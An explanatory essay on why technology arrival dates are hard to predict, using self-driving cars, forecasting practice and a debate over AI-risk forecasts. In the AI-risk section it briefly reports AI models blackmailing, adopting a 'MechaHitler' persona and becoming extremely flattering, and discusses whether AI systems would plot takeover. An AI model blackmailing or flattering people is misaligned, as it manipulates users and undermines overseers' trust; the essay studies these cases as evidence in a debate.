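# Why it is hard to predict when a technology will arrive, and what self-driving cars show about it

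## What a prediction about a technology has to specify

Technology forecasting is the attempt to estimate what machines will be able to do and when. Estimates of timing have the worse reputation, because people who correctly foresaw a machine have often been wrong about its date by years or decades. Self-driving cars are a good case to study because many people publicly predicted the year they would arrive, and those years have now passed. A prediction with a date often claims less than it seems to, so it helps to know what it claims before asking why dates go wrong.

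Economic forecasters have a joke about this: "Give them a number or give them a date, but never both." This wording is rule eight in *Fiedler's Forecasting Rules*, an undated SermonSearch page in a collection of material for preachers. Edgar Fiedler (1929–2003) was an American business economist who served in the US Treasury in the early 1970s. He is a plausible author of the line, but the page gives its source as unknown, and a shorter list that a second SermonSearch page takes from Paul Dickson's book *The Official Rules* omits it. The evidence for other rules on the list is better. CAUSEweb's *Quote: Fiedler on Forecasting* traces the first, about forecasting being difficult, to a business magazine of June 1977, and Gary Stern (2001), in *The Economy Rarely Takes Direction from Forecasters*, credits Fiedler with another.

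Politicians have their own version of this advice. The earliest example in Barry Popik's *Never put a number and a date in the same sentence*, a collection of dated quotations, is from the Boston Globe of August 9, 1988. Michael Dukakis, then running for US president, credited the advice to the former British prime minister Harold Wilson and then declined to publish a detailed spending plan. Later that month his opponent, George Bush, promised 30 million jobs over eight years. Dukakis quoted Wilson again and offered no figure. Popik could not establish when Wilson said it or whether he was the first.

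The joke is sound advice for a forecaster who never wants to be proved wrong. Popik quotes Robert Dye, a bank economist, who explained in 2017 that a forecast of 2.5 percent growth with no date attached will probably come true at some point. No one can ever show that such a forecast is wrong, because it has no deadline. A date with no number is nearly as safe, because something will have happened by then. A forecast with both can be checked on that date and found wrong. Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, recalled that the US economy grew at an annual rate above 7 percent in the second half of 1999, more than twice what the consensus of forecasters had predicted at the start of that period.

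In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who runs forecasting competitions, said that prominent pundits have learned to sound bold without making claims that could be proved wrong. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so listeners cannot assess their accuracy. Tetlock thought this was quite rational of them, given how often events surprise everyone.

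### The five parts of a testable prediction

Tetlock's alternative is the forecasting tournament, in which entrants attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined periods, so that someone can score their forecasts. For a technology, this means specifying five things: the capability, the scale and place, the date, the probability, and the test that will determine whether the prediction came true. The prediction "self-driving cars will be here by 2020" specifies only a rough date.

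The forecast does not specify the capability, because "self-driving" could describe a car that keeps its lane while its owner watches the road, or a car with no steering wheel. Carmakers were selling the first kind well before 2020, so the forecast was safe if it meant that kind and very bold if it meant the second. The listener cannot tell which the speaker meant, and the speaker can choose either meaning once 2020 comes.

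"Here" also leaves scale and place unclear. It might mean one suburb or a whole country, and twenty cars or twenty million. Forecasters can leave these details vague even when they define their other terms carefully. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells. The terms specified the kind of food and a maximum menu price of $100, but not what it meant to "regularly" sell a dish or what counted as a restaurant. As a result, it was still unclear near the end of 2021 who had won, and the dispute went to an arbiter.

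Dates in predictions are often less precise than they look. "By 2020" could mean by the end of 2019 or by the end of 2020. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a website where the public makes and scores forecasts, require a question's text to give its date or period explicitly, in a form such as "before January 1, 2040". The date when the speaker made the prediction also matters, because it determines the prediction's horizon, which is the time between making the prediction and the date it names. A prediction that something will happen by 2020 had a horizon of eight years if made in 2012 and about one year if made in 2019. Predicting eight years ahead is very different from predicting one year ahead, and readers can't tell which the speaker did if the quotation is undated.

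A prediction also has to specify a probability. "Will be here" sounds certain, though the speaker may have meant something closer to 60 percent. Softer wording doesn't help. Tetlock pointed out in Wharton Magazine's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that "could happen" is compatible with a probability of 1 percent or 99 percent. A single outcome can't refute a forecast that gives self-driving cars a 70 percent chance, because the forecast also allows a 30 percent chance that they fail to appear. But many such forecasts together can be checked for calibration, which means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Speakers still have a reason to leave the number out. In Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says 95 percent and turns out right has done fine, but one who says 100 percent and turns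 out right becomes the person everybody goes to.

Finally, a prediction needs a written rule that settles whether it came true, which forecasters call the resolution criteria. Metaculus says these criteria should leave little room for discretion, cover the edge cases, and name a fallback in case the chosen data source stops publishing. It also recommends the clairvoyance test, which it credits to Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and answer it definitively. Metaculus gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" and "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as examples of questions that have trouble passing. The 2020 sentence has the same problem, because a clairvoyant who could see every road in the world on the last day of 2020 would still have to ask what the speaker meant by "self-driving" and by "here".

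Criteria can also be clear but test the wrong thing. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways technical questions fail. For example, if the criteria for self-driving cars required only that a car drive itself without help, a single trip around an empty car park would meet them. A related fault is a title that overstates or understates what the criteria require, which Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check for.

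Making predictions precise involves what Tetlock described as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Anyone can settle whether one named company will charge the public for rides without a driver in one named city by the end of the year, but the answer is little help in predicting how people will get around in twenty years. People care about the larger question of whether cars that drive themselves will replace driving, but nobody can score it. Tetlock proposed writing clusters of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. Margaret Levi, a political scientist in the audience, objected that the small answers may not add up to the large one. Tetlock conceded that they need not, and claimed only that they make a given answer to the large question more or less plausible. That seems a fair defense, though someone still has to judge how much each small answer should count.

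Most public statements about technology do not specify all of this. "Cars will one day drive themselves everywhere" describes a fairly clear capability but gives no date, so it could be proved right but never wrong. It is an undated claim, a prediction that something will happen, or never will, with no time limit. A dated claim predicts that something will happen by, or not before, a stated time. "By 2020 the car will have changed beyond recognition" has a date but no clear capability, so no one could check it when 2020 came. "By the end of 2020 a member of the public will be able to buy a car that needs no human driver on any road in the United States" has both, and people could have judged it right or wrong on January 1, 2021. Some dated claims, such as "self-driving cars will be here by 2020", are as hard to check as undated ones.

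### The terms for automated driving

People usually describe a self-driving car's capability using a scale that the engineering society SAE first issued in 2014. The current version, in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does and what the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives. The car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. |
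| 1 | Driver assistance | The person drives. The system helps with either steering or speed. |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system handles steering and speed together. The person supervises constantly. |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under certain conditions. The person must take over when it signals. |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under certain conditions and copes with its own failures. It never needs a person to take over. |
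| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives wherever and whenever a person could. |

The largest break comes between Levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a Level 2 system that follows the car ahead and holds its lane in a motorway traffic jam. The person is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to the chart that SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), printed to explain the standard. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported that the 2021 revision introduced the name "driver support systems" for Levels 1 and 2, to distinguish them from the "automated driving systems" of Levels 3 to 5.

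Levels 3 and 4 differ mostly in what happens when something goes wrong. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 3 system that cannot continue hands control back to the driver, with enough notice for an inattentive person to get ready. A Level 4 system has to deal with the problem itself, for instance by pulling over, so the person in the car can be asleep, or the car can be empty.

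The levels on the scale classify driving features, and they are not successive stages of progress, each a few years after the last. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that a level describes a feature rather than a whole vehicle because a feature may be switched off or unavailable for part of a trip. A level also means little without the operational design domain, which is the places, speeds and weather for which the makers designed the feature. A shuttle that drives slowly along one private road in dry weather can be Level 4, and so can a car that drives throughout a city at night in the rain. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" therefore specifies a capability but not the scale or place, which account for most of the difficulty.

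A car is driverless when no person in it is responsible for driving or supervising. A Level 4 car being tested with an employee supervising from the front seat is not driverless in this sense. A robotaxi is a driverless car that members of the public can hail for a ride. Remote assistance is help that staff elsewhere give a driverless car when it is stuck or unsure, such as advising it on a way around a blocked lane. SAE added that term in 2021, along with "remote driving", in which a person elsewhere steers or brakes the car. The dispute over whether self-driving cars have arrived is partly about how much remote help a car can receive and still count as self-driving.

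Using these terms, a forecaster could have rewritten the 2020 sentence as "There is a 40 percent chance that, before January 1, 2021, robotaxis will be carrying paying passengers every day in at least five US cities. Remote assistance is allowed, but remote driving is not. Regulators' permit records and the companies' published fares will settle the question. If those are unavailable, reports in two national newspapers will." The 40 percent is only an example. This version is clumsier, but two people who disagreed about it in 2015 could have checked in 2021 who was closer.

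### Demonstration, service and widespread use

That version also had to choose an event. People often confuse three events, and "here by 2020" could refer to any of them. The first demonstration is when a machine first performs the task, usually on a route and in weather that its builders chose. First commercial service begins when members of the public can pay to use the technology. Widespread use comes when a large share of the people who could use it do so. Widespread use has no natural threshold, so the forecaster has to set one, such as a tenth of all urban car trips or half of new cars sold.

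Some engineers have long used separate labels for the stages of a technology. In Tetlock's class, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described NASA's technology readiness levels, which distinguish equipment that has worked in the laboratory, worked in the field, or flown on a mission. Brooks said that before the scale existed, people used very fuzzy terms for how good a technology was. The labels let a project manager see whether equipment was fit to use. NASA's scale stops at use on a mission and does not cover how widely a product spreads through a population.

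Different decisions depend on different dates. An engineer in 2015 might say that self-driving cars will arrive in 2020, meaning a first demonstration. A city official deciding whether to build a parking garage meant to last forty years needs the date of widespread use, and could make a bad decision by relying on the engineer's date even if it proved correct. A legislator drafting insurance rules would need the date of the first commercial service, which falls between the other two.

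Even the start of service in a single city can have several possible dates. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo is the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. "Expand" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and FutureSearch notes that these fall months apart.

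## Predictions that say what will happen but not when

Some forecasters deliberately give no date because they believe they can know that a technology is coming but not when. This is the view of AI held by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests on one prediction that they think anyone can make with confidence: people who build AI more capable than humans will, by default, lose control of it.

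### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide questions about the future into easy calls and hard calls. A call is easy when nearly every path leads to the same result. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube will melt in hot water without working out where each molecule will go. With technology, the easy call is that someone will eventually build a machine that the laws of physics allow. The year is a hard call because it depends on the path events take.

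Yudkowsky and Soares use the historical example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first correctly predicted nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, points out that Szilard did not and could not add that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years. That would have been very valuable to know, but although he was the first to see that a bomb was possible, he still could not know how long it would take to build one.

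Szilard's warning is a good example, though it did include some timing. A prediction that somebody would eventually build atomic bombs would have given the government no reason to act in 1939. Wellerstein (2026), in *Strange even to the men who used them*, traces the idea of such bombs to the novelist H.G. Wells, a quarter of a century before the discovery of nuclear fission. Wells was also right that they would be built, but a government that started a bomb program after reading him would have known of no reaction that could power one. Szilard's letter was worth acting on because the weapon might come within a few years.

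Yudkowsky and Soares also give recent evidence that it is hard to predict when AI will reach a given level. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later their estimate was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033. An estimate that moved sixteen years in two years deserved little trust. But this supports only half of the argument, because it shows that people were bad at predicting the date and leaves open whether the event itself is easy to predict.

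The everyday examples also differ from the technological ones because the forecaster knows roughly how long to wait, even without knowing exactly how the outcome will come about. A lottery has a scheduled draw, and the ice cube in the book has ten minutes to melt. If the cube were still solid after an hour, everyone would conclude that the prediction had gone wrong. Similarly, a physicist cannot predict the second in which an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but can be almost certain that it will decay within an hour. The predictions "someone will eventually build superhuman AI" and "cars will one day drive themselves everywhere" have no such time frame.

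Quirk, who mostly agrees with the book, also objects that comparing a forecast about AI to melting ice suggests the kind of confidence people have in a law of nature. He doubts that the argument supports that much confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept that easy predictions are sometimes wrong. One of their examples is Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

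### Right about the machine and wrong about the year

*Timing Technology*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes a broader case for undated claims. It discusses a 1988 book in which the technology writer Stewart Brand described his visit to the MIT Media Lab, which Nicholas Negroponte led, and what its researchers expected from the machines they were working on. Reading the book three decades later, Gwern found their expectations remarkably accurate. Much of what they described had become ordinary life, including the spread of broadband and the effects of pocket-sized computers.

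Gwern also noticed how few of the people in the book went on to get rich. Repeatedly, someone was right about a product that others thought insane but was off by a few years, and somebody whom Brand never mentions made the money. Smartphones come up often in the book, and the company General Magic was pursuing nearly the same vision from 1989. Smartphones did not take off until the mid-2000s, and then Apple and Google, both latecomers, did best out of them. Gwern quotes an industry observer, Eric Jackson, who had expected smartphones to take off in the middle of 2004 and was "disappointed over and over again" until they suddenly did. The investors in Pets.com were also right that Americans would buy dog food online, but their shares fell to about zero. In 2019 another company, Chewy, went public with billions of dollars in revenue from the same idea.

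This is suggestive evidence that people predict what will be built better than when, but it rests on one reader's judgment of an unusually talented laboratory, made when the successes were easy to recognize. A vague description of pocket computers can look like a correct prediction once everyone has a smartphone. The record might look less impressive if it were measured against criteria fixed in 1988.

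A date would not have solved all of the investors' problems either. Gwern imagines someone who knew in 2000 that by 2010 the founder of the most successful social network would be worth at least $10 billion. This knowledge would have been very hard to profit from, because it did not identify the company and nobody sold shares in social networking as a whole. The car industry had 272 companies in 1909. Three became the leaders, and two of those later went bankrupt.

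A prediction without a date also makes it hard to judge what a failure means. After the videophone appeared at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and did not catch on, people said the reason was that nobody wanted to put on makeup before answering a call. In 2012 Gwern watched an aunt video-chat with her daughter on an iPhone, and concluded that the earlier videophones had not been good enough. Gwern argues that repeated failure is a reason to try a good idea less often, but never proof that people should stop trying it. The essay compares this to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among slot machines whose payouts are unknown. The player picks each machine with a probability equal to their current estimate of the chance that it is the best one, so they play a machine that keeps losing less and less often but never rule it out. This seems sensible, but it requires the player to lower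 their estimate after each failure, and someone who believes only that videophones will succeed "eventually" cannot work out how much to lower it.

### The case against leaving out the date

In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call a forecast without a time frame absurd, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in a 2015 review for Econlib. They do not think that the people who make such forecasts are usually dishonest. When someone makes a forecast, the speaker and audience share a rough sense of the period it covers, so it seems clear. Years later, people have forgotten what that period was, and because nobody wrote it down, it becomes a matter of opinion. For example, a speaker who told a conference in 2015 that cars would soon be driving themselves could honestly remember, ten years later, having meant the 2030s. Some of the audience would remember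 it differently, and nobody could settle the disagreement.

That explanation is more charitable than Tetlock's, which was that pundits stay vague because it protects their standing with people who already agree with them, but either way the listener gets a vague prediction.

Another story from *Superforecasting* shows how much disagreement vague wording can hide, in this case about likelihood. In March 1951 an American intelligence report described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked his team what odds they had meant. They had all agreed on the wording, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The word "eventually" can hide just as much disagreement about when something will happen.

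Tetlock and Gardner's objection applies less well to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they have no unspoken time frame for anyone to forget. They say that smarter-than-human AI might take another ten years or might follow from a breakthrough tomorrow. Nobody could score that forecast in a tournament, but a listener can still learn from it that Yudkowsky and Soares would not be surprised by an early arrival.

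The technology analyst Benedict Evans makes a different complaint in his 2020 essay *Not even wrong*. The title is the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for statements too empty to count as mistakes, and Evans applies it to two common remarks about new inventions. People dismiss a machine because it looks like a toy, and its defenders answer that people always say that about important inventions. Neither remark has any predictive value, because many important machines started out looking like toys and so did many that went nowhere. Evans wants a theory of why the machine will get better, or why it won't.

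Evans compares two machines that both looked useless. The Wright brothers' aircraft could fly about 200 meters, and the Bell Rocket Belt, worn on the back, could fly for 21 seconds. Nothing in principle stopped the aircraft from improving quickly, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The Rocket Belt burned almost a liter of fuel every second, so a half-hour flight would have required nearly two tonnes of fuel, which nobody can carry. Evans points out that people could calculate this in 1962. It would have been worthwhile to predict at the time that the aircraft would become useful and the Rocket Belt would not, even without giving dates.

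Evans asks for a theory rather than a date, but a good theory often provides a rough date too. The sensible conclusion about virtual reality in the 1980s and 1990s was, in his words, "forget about this for 20 years". Computer parts were getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate, and headsets would become practical once the parts were cheap enough. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, similarly blamed the cost of sensors, displays and batteries in an interview that Gwern quotes.

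Sometimes no such trend exists. Hiram Maxim, who tried to build a flying machine in the late nineteenth century, wrote that he had everything working except the engine. Steam engines were too heavy for their power, and the internal combustion engine eventually solved the problem. Evans comments that hoping for something new without knowing what it is or when it will come "is not a plan". Evans thought self-driving cars might be in the same position. Machine learning had given engineers a clear route to cars that worked pretty well, but the last 10 percent could be 90 percent of the effort and might need a different invention. If so, a forecaster could understand all the progress so far and still have no basis for predicting a date.

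### The charge that the case for AI catastrophe cannot be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, made what sounds like the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three argue that a theory about how AI systems behave should make predictions about existing systems. They call a theory that only makes predictions about future superhuman systems "functionally unfalsifiable", because nobody can test it in time. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee today's language models and then claiming, whenever new evidence appeared, that their theory had been compatible with it all along.

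Barnett and his co-authors want a prediction about earlier AI systems. They do not object that the book gives no year, and a year would not satisfy them. If Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that AI would kill everyone by 2040, people could check the prediction in 2040 but could not test it before then.

The prediction that someone will build superhuman AI has no date. It is separate from the conditional claim that if someone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Years without superhuman AI might reduce confidence that anyone will build it, but they are not evidence about what would happen if someone did. The essay argues against the conditional claim, so it does not affect Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for not naming a year.

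Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems. Their online appendix lists cases such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update. They take these as signs of drives alien to humans. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all distinctly human. A user called S.K. on the forum LessWrong answered with an example that is harder to explain that way, a persona obsessed with spirals that emerged in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

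The critics also argue that the theory most naturally implies that people should be catching AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, both sides should expect today's models to behave well, and their good behavior neither refutes the pessimists nor confirms the optimists' view of superhuman systems. The critics do have evidence that companies have made successive models more controllable by finding and fixing problems. The two sides disagree about whether this will keep working on much more capable systems.

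On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that demanding empirical evidence misses the point. The reader wrote that many arguments about AI risk are logical, and that there are good reasons to expect dangerous behavior not to appear, or to be easy to counter, until systems are very capable. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the arguments are worthless, but a less convincing defense of near-certainty. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually tell others where to look for it beforehand, and it is fair to expect something similar from anyone that confident about AI.

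Two other readers on the forum tried to turn their disagreement into a bet, which required a deadline. The one who doubted that AI would soon transform the world offered to pay the other $1,000 immediately. If no such transformation had happened by the end of 2034, the other would pay back $2,000, increased in line with world share prices. Without that deadline, the doubter could never have collected. The doubter had to pay first because the other reader saw no value in winning money after a catastrophe, or after AI had made everyone rich. They put off agreeing on the final terms.

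### What waiting can teach

However long people have waited for a technology, it could still arrive later. Waiting therefore can't disprove a prediction that it will arrive someday, or prove a prediction that it never will. Only its arrival can settle the question, as the Wright brothers' flight did in 1903, when it proved the first prediction right for flying machines and the second wrong.

That does not mean that waiting teaches nothing. A long wait can make a claim less likely without refuting it, and probability theory shows by how much. Let p be the probability, when the wait begins, that the thing will ever come. Let S(t) be the chance that the wait is longer than t years if it does come. There are two ways to have seen nothing after t years. The thing may be coming but taking longer than t, which has probability p × S(t), or it may never be coming, which has probability 1 − p. The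 probability that it will still come is the share of the total that belongs to the first case:

P(ever | not yet by t) = pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a machine will come, and thinks that if it does, the wait will average 10 years. Suppose also that the wait is exponential, which means that if the machine is coming, its chance of arriving in the next year stays the same however long people have already waited. Then S(t), the chance that a machine that is coming has still not arrived after t years, is e^(−t/10), and S(20) is about 0.135. Among 1,000 such forecasts, the machine would be coming in 900 and would never come in 100. After 20 years, it would still not have arrived in about 122 of the 900. That leaves about 222 forecasts in which no machine has arrived, and it is still coming in 122 of them. The person's belief that the machine will come should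 therefore have fallen from 90 percent to about 55 percent.

The answer depends heavily on how long the person expected to wait. The table shows how much belief should remain, starting from 90 percent, for average waits of 10 and 50 years.

| Years without arrival | Average wait of 10 years | Average wait of 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 77% | 88% |
| 20 | 55% | 86% |
| 30 | 31% | 83% |
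| 40 | 14% | 80% |

Two people who were both 90 percent sure in 2010 that cars would one day drive themselves everywhere could still have had very different waits in mind. If one expected an average wait of 10 years and the other 50, then after 20 years without such cars, the first should be close to undecided and the second almost as confident as before. Someone who makes an undated claim doesn't specify S(t), so nobody can work out how much the wait should count against the claim, and in practice it never does.

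Someone who is 90 percent sure that the machine will eventually arrive should become less sure if twenty years pass without it, unless they thought it had no chance of arriving in that time. Their belief today has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If the machine arrives, their belief will rise to 100 percent, so if it doesn't, their belief must fall below 90 percent to keep the average at 90. Someone who was completely certain from the start would also have no reason to change their belief.

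People who are nearly certain come close to that last condition. With the same average wait of 10 years, someone who starts out 99 percent sure that the machine will arrive should still be 93 percent sure after 20 years without it, while someone who starts at 50 percent should be down to 12 percent. This is one reason to examine claims that an event is easy to predict, since a forecaster who starts out too confident will also be slow to lower that confidence when the event doesn't happen.

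Assuming an exponential wait simplifies the arithmetic, but it is not very realistic for most machines, which need years of development before they have any chance of arriving. If everyone agrees in 1990 that useful virtual reality is at least fifteen years away, then S(15) is 1 and fifteen years without it should change nobody's mind. Other evidence, such as a prototype that improves every year, can justify more confidence even as the wait gets longer. People also have to agree that the technology has not yet arrived, and they often disagree about whether self-driving cars have.

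### Which decisions need a date

For an investor, the date can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Suppose the investor could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. A payoff of 100 is then worth 100/1.1^5, or about 62, today if it comes in 5 years, and 100/1.1^15, or about 24, if it comes in 15. If it costs 40 to take part, the investment is worth making only if the payoff comes within about 9.6 years, so knowing that it will come someday is not enough to decide. A payoff 20 years away, roughly the time between Brand's book and the success of the smartphone, is worth only about 15.

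The same applies to anyone who can only make the choice once. A founder can usually afford only one attempt at a time, and a 20-year-old thinking of becoming a truck driver would want to know whether driverless trucks are five years away or forty. A government that pays for research is in a better position, because it can support many attempts over decades. Gwern argues that such funders can use undated forecasts to decide which old failures to revisit when somebody invents a missing part or it becomes cheap.

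Precautions that take a long time to prepare are different, because the reason to begin may be much the same across a wide range of arrival dates. Suppose a precaution costs 2, takes ten years to put in place, and from then on would prevent a loss of 100. A government can start now or a year from now. The choice matters only if the dangerous machine arrives in the eleventh year, when only a government that started now would be ready. If the wait is exponential and averages 20 years, the chance of arrival in that year is about 3 percent; if it averages 60 years, the chance is about 1.4 percent. At the same 10 percent discount rate, the expected loss from delaying is worth about 1.0 today in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Delaying saves only about 0.2, so the government should start now in both cases.

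Deciding when to start a precaution does require some information about timing. If the average wait were 500 years, the expected loss from a year's delay would be less than 0.1, and it would be better to put the precaution off. A prediction that "it may well come within a few decades" is enough to justify starting, whereas "it will come someday" is not. A more exact date would not change the decision.

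Yudkowsky and Soares make essentially this argument for acting without a date. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it is far away, and that people who wait for an exact date will never act. Quirk reaches a similar conclusion about the size of the risk. He is less sure than they are that superhuman AI would turn on people, but he thinks nobody should build it whether the chance is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

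The argument is stronger for some precautions than for others. Paying once for research or emergency plans resembles the example above. But Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop advancing AI, and every year it lasted, people would go without whatever benefits further progress would have brought. If dangerous AI were fifty years away, stopping now could mean giving up decades of fairly safe progress, so for this precaution it matters a good deal when the danger will arrive.

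Anyone who calls for precautions because a machine may come soon has made a claim that the passing years can partly test, unlike a claim with no date at all. They imply that S(t), the probability that the machine has not arrived by time t, falls noticeably within a few years, so it should count against their claim if nothing arrives in that time. A person who warns in 2026 that a machine could easily come within ten years can give the same warning in 2036, but to be equally confident they would need new evidence that it was getting closer.

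## What counts as the arrival of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars arrived in 1987, 2015, 2020 or 2026, or have not arrived yet, depending on what counts as arrival. The table lists seven reasonable definitions.

| What "self-driving cars have arrived" might mean | When it happened |
|---|---|
| A vehicle drives itself on a public road with people aboard | 1987, near Munich |
| A passenger rides on a public road with no driver in the car | October 2015, in Austin, Texas |
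| Members of the public can pay for driverless rides in some area | October 2020, near Phoenix, Arizona |
| Driverless taxi services operate in ten US cities | 2026 |
| A privately owned car makes whole trips without supervision | Not yet |
| A car drives anywhere that a person can (SAE Level 5) | Not yet |
| Most new cars drive themselves, or such cars cover most miles | Not yet |

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometers on a public freeway at 90 kilometers an hour. The people inside kept their hands off the controls, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounted in a 2018 blog post. In 2015 Google let Steve Mahan, who is blind, ride alone through Austin in one of its prototypes. Google's project later became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2020.

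Suppose someone had predicted in 2012 that self-driving cars would be here by the end of 2020. They could point to Chandler and say the prediction had come true nearly three months early. A listener who took the prediction to mean that they could stop driving by then would think it badly wrong, and in most of the United States they would still think so six years later.

Even the ten-city threshold has no single date, because forecasters can disagree about when a city counts as open. Waymo passed ten US cities between the start of 2026, when it operated in five, and early September, when it operated in 14. But it often opens a city gradually. In San Diego and Tampa, it began at the start of September with some of the people who had signed up, and announced on October 14 that anyone there could use the app (*From the road*, 2026). A forecaster who requires a service open to everyone would count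 those two cities six weeks later than one who requires only some customers. The difference matters for bets on a ten-city threshold, such as the one made by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

The privately owned car is closest to what people had in mind a decade ago. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that people first imagined a family car that would take them wherever they told it to go, whereas "self-driving car" now usually refers to a taxi. Mercedes has sold a Level 3 system for some motorways, but it still needs a driver. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still required constant supervision in the spring of 2026, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Brooks noted that no company claimed to have reached Level 5, which would mean a car that can drive itself anywhere.

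### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa joined. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, gave the total as 13 metropolitan areas, although he names 14. A count of cities also leaves out how much fleet sizes differ. Waymo does not publish the number of cars in each place, but Herger cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 around Phoenix, about 100 in Dallas, and only a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver.

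Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 cars that each week gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses more recent figures from California's regulator to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September 2026. That was almost as many as the whole company gave in February. September's total was 50 percent higher than a year earlier, but its weekly rate was only about 8 percent above the previous peak in April, so growth in California had slowed.

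Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September. They had no passenger for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been moving cars around to prepare new areas. A forecaster who measures arrival by miles driven has to decide whether to count miles without passengers, because excluding them cuts the total nearly in half.

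A service can also shrink after it has arrived. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and returned them at the end of July. By the autumn it was expanding quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that all of the new territory would open within a week.

All this is still very small compared with ordinary driving. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. At its February rate, Waymo would drive about 210 million miles a year, or roughly one in every 15,000. Even in San Francisco, where Waymo has the most cars, its fleet is "tiny compared to the number of cars", Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* in August 2026.

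The other American services are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox runs cars with no steering wheel in limited parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free and open only to applicants it had accepted. Cruise, owned by General Motors, led the field until late 2023, when GM suspended the service after one of its cars dragged a person whom another car had just hit. GM shut Cruise down in December 2024. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counts only Waymo and Zoox as players in the US market. He leaves out Tesla, which in mid-2026 still put staff in its taxis or in a car behind them.

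China has services on a similar scale to Waymo's. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go taxis gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Waymo gave 4.08 million in California in the same quarter of 2026. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis in several cities.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks is a former MIT professor and a co-founder of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He was tired of pundits who made wild predictions and took no responsibility for being wrong, so he attached dates to his own and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050.

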